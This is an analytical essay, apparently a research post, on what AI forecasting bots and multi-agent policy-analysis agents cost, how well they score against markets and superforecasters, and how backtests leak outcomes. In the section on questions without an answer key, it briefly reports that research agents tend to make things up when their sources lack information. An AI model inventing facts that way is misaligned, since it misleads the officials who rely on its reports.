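Murphy tested BLF on 400 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. Half came from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half were about data series such as share prices. All the questions had already been resolved, so Murphy restricted BLF's searches to earlier dates, but answers can still leak in this kind of test. A second model checked the search results BLF had used and flagged 1.5% as containing later information.

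The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Murphy reports a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 50.

BLF scored 73.3. A baseline with no language model, which copied market prices where they existed and used historical rates otherwise, scored 69.9. BLF also beat two of the three leading AI systems in the comparison, but its lead over the third, Grok 4.20, could be due to chance.

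Most of the gain over the baseline came from the data questions, where BLF scored 62.7 and the baseline 58.3. On the market questions, BLF scored 83.8 and the market price alone scored 81.5, a difference that could also be chance. For those questions, 63 cents bought little more than looking up the price would have. Governments often need forecasts on questions that have no market, and for these the comparison with historical rates is more relevant.

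The belief state added 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, but brought no measurable gain with GPT-5.4. It adds hardly any cost, since the model writes the update in the same call as its next action. It might even save money, because a version that kept only the summary and the latest result did no worse in a test on 100 other questions, and would have fewer old results to reread. Calibration brought no clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it had significantly improved the forecasts of Metaculus's bots in early 2025.

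Murphy also tested changes to BLF one at a time on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament, using a score on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0. Unchanged, BLF scored 39.5. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Flash lowered the score by 7.2 points, removing the belief state by 4.4, removing search by 2.8 and reducing the reasoning effort by 2.0. The margins of error were about 15 points either way, so this ranking is tentative. On ForecastBench, reducing the reasoning effort did not lower the score.

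### Why repeated runs stop helping

Suppose that each run's forecast differs from the best forecast the evidence allows, and that these differences have variance v. Part of the variance is shared, because every run reads the same news and has the same habits of thought. The rest is particular to each run, for example an unlucky choice of search terms. If r is the correlation between runs, the shared part is rv and the individual part is (1 − r)v. Averaging K runs divides only the individual part by K:

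variance of the average = v × (r + (1 − r)/K)

With r = 0.7, five runs reduce the variance to 0.76v, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.7v. The next table applies the formula at BLF's cost per run.

| Runs | Cost per question | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.13 | 1.00v | 1.00v | 1.00v |
| 5 | $0.63 | 0.44v | 0.76v | 0.92v |
| 10 | $1.25 | 0.37v | 0.73v | 0.91v |
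| 100 | $12.50 | 0.31v | 0.70v | 0.90v |
| No limit | No limit | 0.30v | 0.70v | 0.90v |

At r = 0.7, going from five runs to 100 multiplies the cost by 20 and removes less than 8% of the remaining variance.

The effect on the Brier score is smaller still, because the score includes uncertainty that no computation can remove. If the best possible forecast is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% will get an average Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, because the event fails to happen one time in five. If a single run has a variance of 0.02 around that forecast, its expected score is 0.18. With r = 0.7, averaging five runs would lower the expected score to about 0.175, and averaging an unlimited number would lower it to 0.174.

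More computation can improve the best possible forecast only if it finds new evidence. An agent that discovers a draft law nobody had noticed may raise the probability from 80% to 97%, which would lower the unavoidable part of the score from 0.16 to 0.03. Fifty more runs on the same articles can't lower it, and no search can find a decision that a minister has not yet made.

The results of Murphy's 113-question test roughly match the formula. A single run had a Brier score of 0.160, and the average of three runs scored 0.148. From these two scores, the formula predicts about 0.146 for five runs and 0.142 for an unlimited number. The median of five runs scored 0.144. On ForecastBench's market questions, BLF's runs typically differed by only about 3 percentage points, so averaging could remove very little error.

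The value of r is hard to measure. Spiro compared three models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This is weak evidence for the 0.7 above because Spiro measured each error against the outcome, which is the same for every model. In the 80% example, two forecasters whose mistakes were completely independent would still show a correlation of 0.16/0.18, or 0.89, because the same unexpected outcome would add to both their errors. Spiro's models also worked without search. His result shows that different models tend to fail on the same questions, but not how much of that failure a better forecaster could have avoided.

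### Different models instead of more runs

If shared errors limit the benefit of averaging, combining forecasters that make different errors should help. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the forecasting company Mantic. For any set of forecasts, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the members minus their spread around the average. In the WorldAtlas example, the average forecast of 57% had a squared error of 0.32. The five runs had a spread of about 0.04, so their squared errors averaged about 0.36.

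Aitchison and colleagues allowed five forecasts for each of 113 questions and tested all 101 ways of dividing them among five models, with at most three from any one model. The best mix used two forecasts from an open-weight model that Mantic had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points on Metaculus's 100-point scale, although it was only the third most accurate model by itself. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other.

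This kind of improvement requires a different choice of models but no more runs. However, on ForecastBench, Murphy found that adding two weaker models to Gemini 3.1 Pro made the forecasts worse. All three models had received the same prompts and search results, so the weaker two added too little variety to make up for their lower accuracy. Mantic's models, by contrast, were all about equally accurate.

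### Could much larger budgets help?

Perhaps today's bots gain little from extra money because their builders do not know how to use it. A team with a large budget would divide the question up, have people research different parts and have someone check the results, rather than ask the same person the same question a hundred times.

Some systems now do this. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes one in which a planner splits a question into several angles, agents investigate them in parallel, and an aggregator reconciles their findings. The system forecast better than strong single agents. Agents with separate assignments should have a lower r in the formula than copies with the same assignment, and they may also find evidence that a single agent would miss.

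Extra research without a plan has done less well. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), Cao, Du and colleagues compared their agent AuditForecast with three deep-research agents, which browse dozens of pages and write long reports. On 142 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, AuditForecast was the most accurate, the cheapest, and ran far fewer searches than the others.

AuditForecast first chooses a quantitative model for the question, such as a standard formula for share prices, and searches for the numbers needed to calculate a starting probability. The agent then looks for relevant facts outside the model and assigns each a multiplier for the odds. For example, a starting probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, and two facts with multipliers of 2 and 1.5 would raise the odds to 0.75, or a probability of 43%. In a small test on 37 questions, choosing the model before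 searching cut the number of searches from 23.9 to 11.7 and made the starting probability more accurate.

The approach also helped a small model. On Polymarket questions, GPT-5.4-mini with AuditForecast beat the full GPT-5.4 with ordinary search, with a Brier score of 0.127 against 0.134. On Kalshi, another prediction market, the larger model stayed slightly ahead. Many of the Polymarket questions were about whether a price would pass some threshold, and a formula can give a starting estimate for these. There is no such formula for whether a coalition will survive, so broad reading may help more with that kind of question.

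These tests don't show what $100 or $500 per question would buy. The top Metaculus bots spent $1.40 per question, and spending 100 times as much on the same design would mostly buy more forecasts to average, which helps only up to a point. A fair test would give the same model several budgets, let developers adapt the design to each, and use questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

Such a test would need about 800 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.01 in the Brier score, which is half the gap between the best language model and the best human forecasters on ForecastBench in October 2025. This assumes that the difference between the two systems' scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1. At $100 per question, the test would cost $80,000, which is less than OpenAI spends on research compute for one researcher in two working days,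 according to the estimate above.

### AI against expert forecasters

Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, were still ahead of AI systems on ForecastBench on April 20, 2026. Their median forecast scored 70.9 on a version of the Brier Index adjusted for difficulty, and the best AI system, Cassi, scored 67.9. Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.8 with a single answer and no search, though it had been shown the human crowd's forecast where one existed. Cassi searches and combines answers, but it scored only 0.1 points higher than that one model call, on a partly different set of questions.

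BLF outscored Cassi by 2.4 points in Murphy's test. The leaderboard uses different questions and an adjusted scale, so adding those points to Cassi's leaderboard score gives only a rough comparison, which would put BLF almost level with the superforecasters. Murphy's test also used past questions, as did the tests behind other claims of equality with superforecasters, and testing on live questions avoids this weakness.

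Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on live questions in the second quarter of 2025. The bots lost by 20 points per question (95% interval 11 to 29). When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, all ten professionals finished above every bot. The professionals still led Metaculus's continuous ranking in May 2026, and the best standard bot was about 16 points behind on a related measure.

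AI does well against less carefully selected opponents. One of Metaculus's standard bots came 33rd among 1,130 participants in its spring 2026 cup, but it ranked in the lower half of the 54 who answered most of the questions. Prediction markets are a harder test. In Cao and colleagues' live results from April and May 2026, AuditForecast with GPT-5.4 had a Brier score of 0.123 on Polymarket, compared with 0.149 for the market's prices, and it also beat the prices on Kalshi.

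If past progress continues in a straight line, AI would match the experts in November 2026 on ForecastBench, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028, and around June 2027 on Metaculus. Developers have released stronger models since the spring comparisons, so the gap may already be smaller or gone. The Metaculus projection assumes simple bots that use a single prompt, and better-designed systems could match the experts sooner.

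## What a strategic or policy analysis costs

Forecasting whether a government will tighten its export rules for AI chips costs about a dollar or less. Advising that government on whether to tighten them takes longer, because an analyst has to find out what the minister wants from the rule, how exporters and rival countries would respond, and what the alternatives are.

A strategic or policy analysis has six parts. The analyst first turns the request into researchable questions, then gathers evidence by searching, reading and taking notes. Next, the analyst models the options, for example by estimating lost export revenue under a strict rule and a mild one, and writes the report. A critic then looks for errors and gaps, and the analyst revises the report. An AI agent can attempt all six parts, and each uses tokens.

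### Three versions at current prices

OpenAI's newest large model, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $8 per million tokens of new input and $40 per million tokens of output (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). Text that the model has recently processed costs $0.40 per million tokens, because OpenAI stores the intermediate results in a cache. This discount matters for long analyses because agents reread their history at every step.

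The next table prices a report by a single agent. The token counts are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Part of the work | New input | Cached input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 20,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 | $0.64 |
| Evidence | 500,000 | 8,000,000 | 50,000 | $9.20 |
| Modelling options | 50,000 | 3,000,000 | 50,000 | $3.60 |
| Writing | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | $1.76 |
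| Criticism | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20,000 | $1.80 |
| Revision | 30,000 | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | $1.84 |
| Total | 720,000 | 13,700,000 | 190,000 | $18.84 |

To gather the evidence, the agent reads 60 documents of about 8,000 tokens (6,000 words) each, plus 20,000 tokens of search results. It takes 80 steps with an average history of 100,000 tokens, which makes 8 million cached tokens. This costs 0.5 × $8 + 8 × $0.40 + 0.05 × $40 = $9.20, about half the total. Some sellers also charge extra for storing text in the cache. For the older GPT-6 Astra, the surcharge is 25% of the input price, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. At that rate, it would add at most $1.44.

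In a more thorough version, a lead agent divides the question among five subagents. Suppose each subagent spends as much on evidence as the single agent did, and the other five parts cost twice as much because the lead agent has more material to combine. The evidence then costs 5 × $9.20 = $46.00 and the other parts cost 2 × $9.64 = $19.28, for a total of $65.28.

In the most expensive version, four teams, each with its own lead agent and subagents, answer the question without seeing each other's work. Three reviewers then check each report by reopening its sources. Each review uses 200,000 tokens of new input, 4 million of cached input and 40,000 of output, which costs $4.80. Finally, an editor agent compares the four revised reports and writes a synthesis.

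| Item | Arithmetic | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by lead agents with subagents | 4 × $65.28 | $261.12 |
| Reviews | 12 × $4.80 | $57.60 |
| Further revisions | 4 × $3.68 | $14.72 |
| Synthesis | $1.60 + $2.00 + $4.00 | $7.60 |
| Total | | $341.04 |

$341 would pay a junior researcher for a little over two hours of work at the $150 hourly wage METR assumed. It is also about a seventh of the median OpenAI researcher's daily agent bill in October. The three versions would cost about $5, $16 and $85 with the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, whose prices are a quarter of Astra's.

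The number of tokens is the weakest part of these estimates. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points more than Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices as Astra for new input and output, and a lower price for cached text. Fable must therefore have used many times more tokens, roughly 20 times if the mix of token types was similar. OpenAI chose this comparison, and Fable's results exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model. But if the analysis of export rules needed 20 times as many tokens as estimated, the single report would cost $377 and the four-team version about $6,800.

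### What research agents cost in tests

Commercial research agents are cheaper than any of these versions. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 144 research questions. Each question had a hidden checklist of about 300 relationships between topics, taken from Wikipedia. Its coverage score combines how many directions a report explored with how far it followed them.

| Agent | Cost per report | Coverage |
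|---|---|---|
| o3 Deep Research | $2.13 | 49% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | $0.56 | 46% |
| Qwen Deep Research | $0.21 | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, searching a copy of Wikipedia | $0.0125 | 43% |

OpenAI's o3 Deep Research cost 170 times as much per report as DeepSeek's small model and scored 7 points higher. The comparison favors DeepSeek's model because it searched a copy of Wikipedia, the source of the checklists used for scoring. Qwen3.8 Max scored 48% with that copy and 37% with ordinary web search. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, scored 57%, so even the best agents left out much of the background that a thorough report could contain.

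Systems with a lead agent use more tokens. Anthropic published the design of one in June 2025. Its lead agent plans the search and starts several subagents that work in parallel, and a separate agent handles the citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* reports that Claude Opus 4 leading subagents that ran the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal research test. In one task, the agents had to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent split up the list and its subagents found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

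In Anthropic's data, which Willison quotes, agents used about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as chats, or about 3.75 times as many as single agents. The estimate above gives almost the same ratio, with 55 million tokens for a lead agent with five subagents and 14.6 million for a single agent.

The extra tokens may explain most of the improvement. Anthropic thinks these systems work mainly because they use enough tokens, and token use was the most important of three factors that together explained 95% of the differences in performance on a web-search test. A fairer comparison would give the single agent the same number of tokens. The S&P 500 task also splits easily, since finding one company's board doesn't depend on finding another's. In the export example, lost revenue depends on how rival countries respond, so subagents working separately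 could easily make conflicting assumptions.

### Fifty physics calculations

Theoretical physics is a useful comparison because it needs little besides reasoning, and some of its answers are easy to check. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in different areas. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. GPT-6 Astra, using web search and no human hints, solved 49 of them for a total of $116.28, or $2.33 per problem attempted. A day of expert time at $150 an hour would cost about 500 times as much as one attempt.

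Astra used about 750,000 tokens per problem, 90% of them cached input. Those tokens would cost about $1.50 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much cheaper model, used 27 times as many tokens and solved 27 problems, at 75 cents per attempt. Without web search, Astra still solved 46 problems at $1.90 per problem, so its training data must have included much of the literature.

Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and their corrected solutions matched Astra's. The experts could settle these disagreements by redoing the calculation, which policy analysts can rarely do when they disagree.

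Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research. Physicists first have to choose a question worth asking and turn it into something they can calculate. If the calculation proves too hard, a good physicist finds an easier question that is still interesting. In the group's experience, current agents are poor at changing direction in this way.

Research that includes more of these steps costs more. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on physics research from beginning to end. GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting cost an average of $26.91 per task on this test, nearly 12 times as much as in TheoPhysEval. The median was $15.24, and 5% of the tasks cost more than about $91. A policy analysis is more like this work than like a single calculation. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the single-agent report in the first table would have cost about $30,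 close to the FrontierPhysics average.

### Questions without an answer key

Policy questions are hard to answer well even when the analysis uses few tokens, partly because people disagree about goals. A strict export rule may reduce a military risk but also cost chipmakers revenue. An agent can estimate both effects, but it can't determine how much revenue the risk reduction is worth. In Forethought's *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), Torges distinguishes learning facts, which AI can speed up greatly, from changing one's values, which still takes experience and choice. Even if an AI accurately simulated what a wiser minister would want, the present minister might still want something else.

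Compute can help people see what they disagree about. An agent could repeat the modelling for five different sets of priorities, which would cost $18 at the earlier estimate of $3.60 each. If the mild rule did better under four of them, people could focus their argument on the fifth.

Missing data is harder to work around. Nobody outside the smuggling networks knows exactly how many restricted chips they move, and reading another hundred articles will mostly turn up the same few guesses. A careful analyst gives a range and checks whether the advice changes across it. AI agents don't always do this, and *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) warns that they tend to make things up when their sources lack the information. The reviewers in the four-team version therefore reopen the sources instead of only reading the report.

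Even after the government has acted, it sees the results of only one option. If chip smuggling declines under the strict rule, it might have declined under the mild one too. Benchmarks avoid this problem by scoring answers against checklists, but what a checklist includes depends on who writes it. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) identified the analytical questions that recur in 3,079 Chinese financial research reports of 99 types. A single expert report covered only about half of the questions for its type, and basing the checklist on a different report changed the ranking of AI agents.

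This finding supports using independent teams. If each report covered a random half of the relevant questions, four reports would cover 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, of them. Real reports overlap more, especially if all four teams run the same AI model. Using different models would reduce the overlap, and it also helps when a program averages repeated forecasts.

Checklists and overall judgements can also give different results. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 reports both for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of knowledge work. Gemini 4 Carbon met 61.8% of the checklist and Claude Opus 5.5 met 61.2%, but Gemini's Elo rating, which comes from head-to-head comparisons, was 1611 and Opus's was 1800. On the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer Opus's work about three times out of four, a difference that a ministry would miss if it compared only the checklist scores.

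### Spending more on a task than in training

Many AI models do better when they use more inference on a task, for instance by reasoning for longer. Forethought's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman 2026) distinguishes two forms of this effect, which is known as test-time scaling. In the first, extra inference helps only up to the largest amount the model used on single tasks in training. In the second, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, performance keeps rising beyond that amount.

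To measure this, Tillman sets a limit N such that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that each used N or less. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops improving. The slope p compares the improvement beyond N with what the earlier trend predicted:

performance at compute C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

Here f is the curve that fits the model's performance below N. Suppose a model scores 60 at N and its curve predicts 70 at 10 times N. If the model scores 65 there, the slope is 0.5, and if it still scores 60, the slope is zero.

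The clearest example is a 2025 experiment by Aghajohari and colleagues, which Tillman describes. They trained two versions of a small model on competition mathematics, with up to about 24,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. The ordinary version scored around 30% at about that length, and more reasoning did not raise its score. The other version, which repeatedly deleted its older reasoning and continued from the most recent part, was still improving at 128,000 tokens, more than five times the training maximum, and had reached about 35%.

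The evidence for the leading commercial models is indirect because developers don't publish how much compute the models use per task in training. Tillman thinks these models became capable of compute extrapolation around the end of 2025, when they learned to summarise their own work and continue. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was still improving its reconstruction of a computer program when it used up its budget of a billion tokens.

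Even with a high ceiling, improvement can be expensive. Tillman cites an analysis by Toby Ord of how much longer AI models must reason to match the benefit a person gets from thinking 10 times as long. Opus 4.5 needed 370 times as many tokens and Opus 4.6 needed 46 times as many, though the error bars are large. If the 46-fold figure applied to policy analysis, one such improvement on the $341 version would raise the cost to about $16,000, and a second would raise it to about $720,000. Charts often obscure this escalation by using a logarithmic axis, on which equal steps represent equal multiples of compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* argues that many people have been too impressed by such charts because they misread them.

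Policy analysis may also gain less than mathematics from long reasoning. Tillman expects high ceilings on these gains mainly where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics or hacking. A model can check whether a step in a proof is valid, but it may not be able to tell whether its tenth draft of an export policy is better than its ninth. Extra compute could then produce a longer or more confident report without better advice.

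### Does the best analysis stay cheap?

This evidence could mean that good analysis will cost very little. Research agents already produce reports for a few dollars, and the price of a given quality keeps falling. According to Newsroom America, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only in September, on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. Token prices fell by just 20%, or 60% for cached text, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the new models also need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks.

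Rising inference costs don't necessarily contradict this reading. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why they rise. An agent may be doing a larger job that would also have cost more with people, or it may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same job. A $341 analysis that replaces two weeks of an analyst's time costs under 3% of the $12,000 in wages, but if the work would take the analyst only an hour, $341 is more than the wages it replaces.

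Alternatively, the best analysis may always cost as much as someone is willing to pay. Suppose a government is about to spend $2 billion on a programme, and better analysis has a 1% chance of preventing a mistake that would waste a tenth of the money. The expected saving is $2 million, almost 6,000 times the cost of the four-team version. Whenever tokens get cheaper, the government could buy a deeper analysis instead of spending less. If two rivals are analysing the same negotiation, each also has a reason to outspend the other.

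Some measured costs fit this pattern. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an early version of GPT-6 Astra attempted 68 open mathematical conjectures with a limit of $300 each. It resolved two, and the other 66 attempts used up their budgets, about $20,000 in total, without a verified result. It also disproved another conjecture, but this did not count because it cost $405. On the long computer tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), Astra cost $838 per solved task and the cheap model Hunyuan hy4 cost $19. Dividing the total costs by these figures suggests that Astra solved about 36 of the 77 tasks and Hunyuan about 15. Hunyuan's low price would not help a customer who needed one of the tasks that only Astra could solve.

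But these tests have automatic checks, so buyers can tell when their spending has improved the result. A minister with a $300,000 report and a $300 report on the same question may have no reliable way to tell which gives better advice. So for most policy questions, the first few hundred dollars look like much better value than the next hundred thousand. Larger budgets make more sense for parts of the analysis that someone can check, such as tracing ownership through thousands of company records or finding errors in an economic model. They would make sense for the whole report only if models became much better at recognising good judgement.

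Waiting can make a deeper analysis cheaper. Tillman notes that later models might do a task for 10% or even 0.1% of today's cost, but that being first can be worth the higher price. Being first is more often worth it for a breakthrough in AI research than for a policy review.

### Interviews, data and secrecy

For many projects, compute will be one of the smaller costs. Suppose an analyst interviews 20 exporters and officials about the chip rule and spends four hours on each interview, including arrangements and notes. At $150 an hour, the interviews cost $12,000, or 35 times as much as the four-team analysis. A survey of 1,000 people would add $10,000 if each response cost $10. AI can draft the questions and summarise the answers for a few dollars, but the project still has to wait for people to reply.

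Interviews may still be a better use of money than more inference. A customs officer can explain how smugglers relabel their shipments, which may not be described on any website. Proprietary data, such as detailed shipping records, can also provide facts that aren't online, and its price doesn't depend on the price of chips. People also have to read the final report. If three officials spend an hour each on it, their time costs $450 at the same wage, which is more than all the tokens cost.

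Secrecy can raise the cost of compute. Anthropic charges 10% more for processing that stays in the United States, which would add only $34 to a $341 analysis. But by default it stores data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, and an agency with classified files may be unable to accept that. The agency could instead run an open-weight model on its own chips. Sixteen chips at $3 an hour each cost about $420,000 a year, whether or not anyone uses them. That comes to $420 per analysis if the agency runs 1,000 a year, but $21,000 if it runs only 20.

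## How AI analysts are trained and checked

An agency that pays $420 for an analysis also needs to know whether the analysis is good, and extra chips often do little to help it find out. In AI research, a developer with twice as many chips can test about twice as many ideas in a week. But a forecaster who gives a ceasefire a 70% chance of lasting the year has to wait until the ceasefire breaks down or the year ends, and a minister who chooses the strict export rule never finds out what the mild one would have done.

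AI researchers can get more evidence by using more chips, but forecasters have to wait for events. This explains much of the gap in demand for compute. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains a forecasting agent on live questions. The system generates about 2,000 questions a day, records the agent's answers, and updates the agent once the outcomes are known. With more chips, the agent could answer more questions, but it would wait just as long for each outcome.

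A single outcome is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% every time while another says 60%. When an event happens, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07, and when it doesn't, the score is worse by 0.13. On average the first forecaster is ahead by only 0.01, so an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 660 questions. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions.

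### Testing on past questions

Developers usually avoid waiting for outcomes by backtesting. They ask a system about events whose outcomes they already know, and let it see only information from before a chosen date. This makes forecasting more like AI research, because extra chips produce results sooner. Murphy could run BLF five times on 400 past questions in one to three hours with 50 parallel workers. Some of those questions were about changes over 90 days, so a live test would have taken three months.

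A backtest is only trustworthy if the system can't learn the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is hard to ensure. Sometimes a system can infer the answer from the fact that the question has already resolved. One test set contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The answer had to be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had this kind of flaw, as did at least 10% of those in another.

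Search engines leak outcomes too. A search limited to January through September 2024 returned a page about the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, dated January, that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize it won that October. Correct dates don't fully solve the problem, because today's search engines may rank old pages by what became important later. A search for Wuhan limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

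The model may also have learned the outcome in training. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's knowledge, and the model normally denied knowing about anything later. But when Paleka and colleagues told it that its knowledge ran to November, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to November 15. It may have guessed, since a November visit was already in the news in October. Telling a model to ignore events after a given date is not a reliable fix because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge comes from after that date.

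Filters catch many leaks in search results, but they use extra compute and remove legitimate evidence. In an audit of BLF's search results by a second model, the filter had caught 320 of 341 leaks but had also removed 30% of the clean results. At least one leak got through on 14 of the 76 questions for which BLF had searched the web. A backtest can therefore make a system look better than it is, because some leaks get through, or worse, because the filter hides evidence the system would have found in live use. Wikipedia is easier to use safely because it keeps old versions of its pages with their dates. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gave small models access to these old versions while training them to forecast.

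The safest questions for testing a model are those whose outcomes came after its release. A new model therefore starts with no such questions and has only a month's worth after a month. Developers can't speed this up with more compute.

### Writing questions automatically

Developers can use AI agents to write more forecasting questions each month. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system for this. Its agents started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and wrote 14,073 questions with exact rules for settling them. Other agents rejected questions that were unclear, uninteresting or hard to settle, and a last step removed duplicates, leaving 1,499 questions. One asked whether the UK's Sentencing Bill would become law by the end of 2025.

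Based on an expert's check of 100 questions, about 96% of the questions were usable (plausibly 92% to 99%), and the system settled about 95% of them correctly (plausibly 90% to 98%). By comparison, Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its human-written questions. The expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. At that rate, checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours and cost about $49,000 at the $150 hourly wage used earlier.

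The automatic system made some of its mistakes on obscure administrative events. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The agents found no news of this and took that as evidence that it had not happened, but finding the answer required searching a database. Governments care about many such events, so a 95% average may overstate the system's accuracy on questions they would ask.

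The questions separated stronger models from weaker ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 scored 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179. Always answering 29%, the share of questions that resolved yes, would have scored about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro used evidence that GPT-5 had already collected, so the gap between those two reflects judgement rather than research. Storing the evidence also means that later tests take little compute, because a new model needs only one call per question.

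Writing questions from old news is faster, since the answers already exist. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this to train a small model called OpenForecaster. They turned about 248,000 articles into 52,000 training questions for $2,200, or about 4 cents each. The 302 questions in their final test set cost $800, or $2.65 each, because they used stronger models and more checks.

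Careful filtering also saved compute. More than 40% of the questions initially selected for training contained their own answers, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions gave better results than training on 30,000 from which Chandak and colleagues had removed only the leaked answers. News still gives a distorted sample because reporters mostly write about things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found a question in another news-based set that nobody would have asked beforehand, about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

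### What it costs to test 50 designs

Building a better forecasting system is AI research and needs experiments. For example, testing 50 designs with different prompts, models or search methods on 1,000 past questions takes 50,000 forecasts.

| Cost per forecast | All 50 designs | Retesting the best five on 1,000 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $5,000 | $500 |
| $0.63 (BLF) | $31,500 | $3,150 |
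| $10 | $500,000 | $50,000 |

A small company or institute would notice an expense of $500,000, but it would hardly affect a large developer's supply of chips.

The retest is necessary because the top score among 50 designs is probably partly due to luck. If all 50 were equally good, and their scores on a question typically differed from the average by 0.1, the top scorer would beat the average by about 0.007. Real improvements are often no larger. Bosse and colleagues had agents split each of 500 questions into three to five smaller ones and research those first, which improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. Even this improvement was not quite statistically significant.

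Luck matters even more when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system that must forecast American politics in 2025 from the standpoint of 2023. If it assumes that one presidential candidate will win and answers every other question accordingly, it has about an even chance of an excellent score. Among 50 designs, a few may do something like this by accident. Rerunning them on the same questions would not reveal this, so the developer needs new questions about other events.

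### Training specialised forecasters

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train models on past questions, scoring a model's several answers to each question with a formula such as the Brier score. Recent examples include OpenForecaster and the models in *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) and *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026). Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic trained its own model.

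| Project | Model size in parameters | Training questions | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForecaster | 8 billion | 54,000 | 8 in each of five rounds |
| Turtel and colleagues | 32 billion | 5,120 | 4 |
| Mantic | 120 billion | about 10,000 | 8 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 35 billion (3 billion active) | 2,113 | 8 |

OpenForecaster's final training run took about 1,000 H100-hours, and the whole project, including experiments, took about 20,000. At $2 per H100-hour, that is $2,000 for the final run and $40,000 in total. The final run was 5% of the total, an even smaller share than OpenAI's in 2024.

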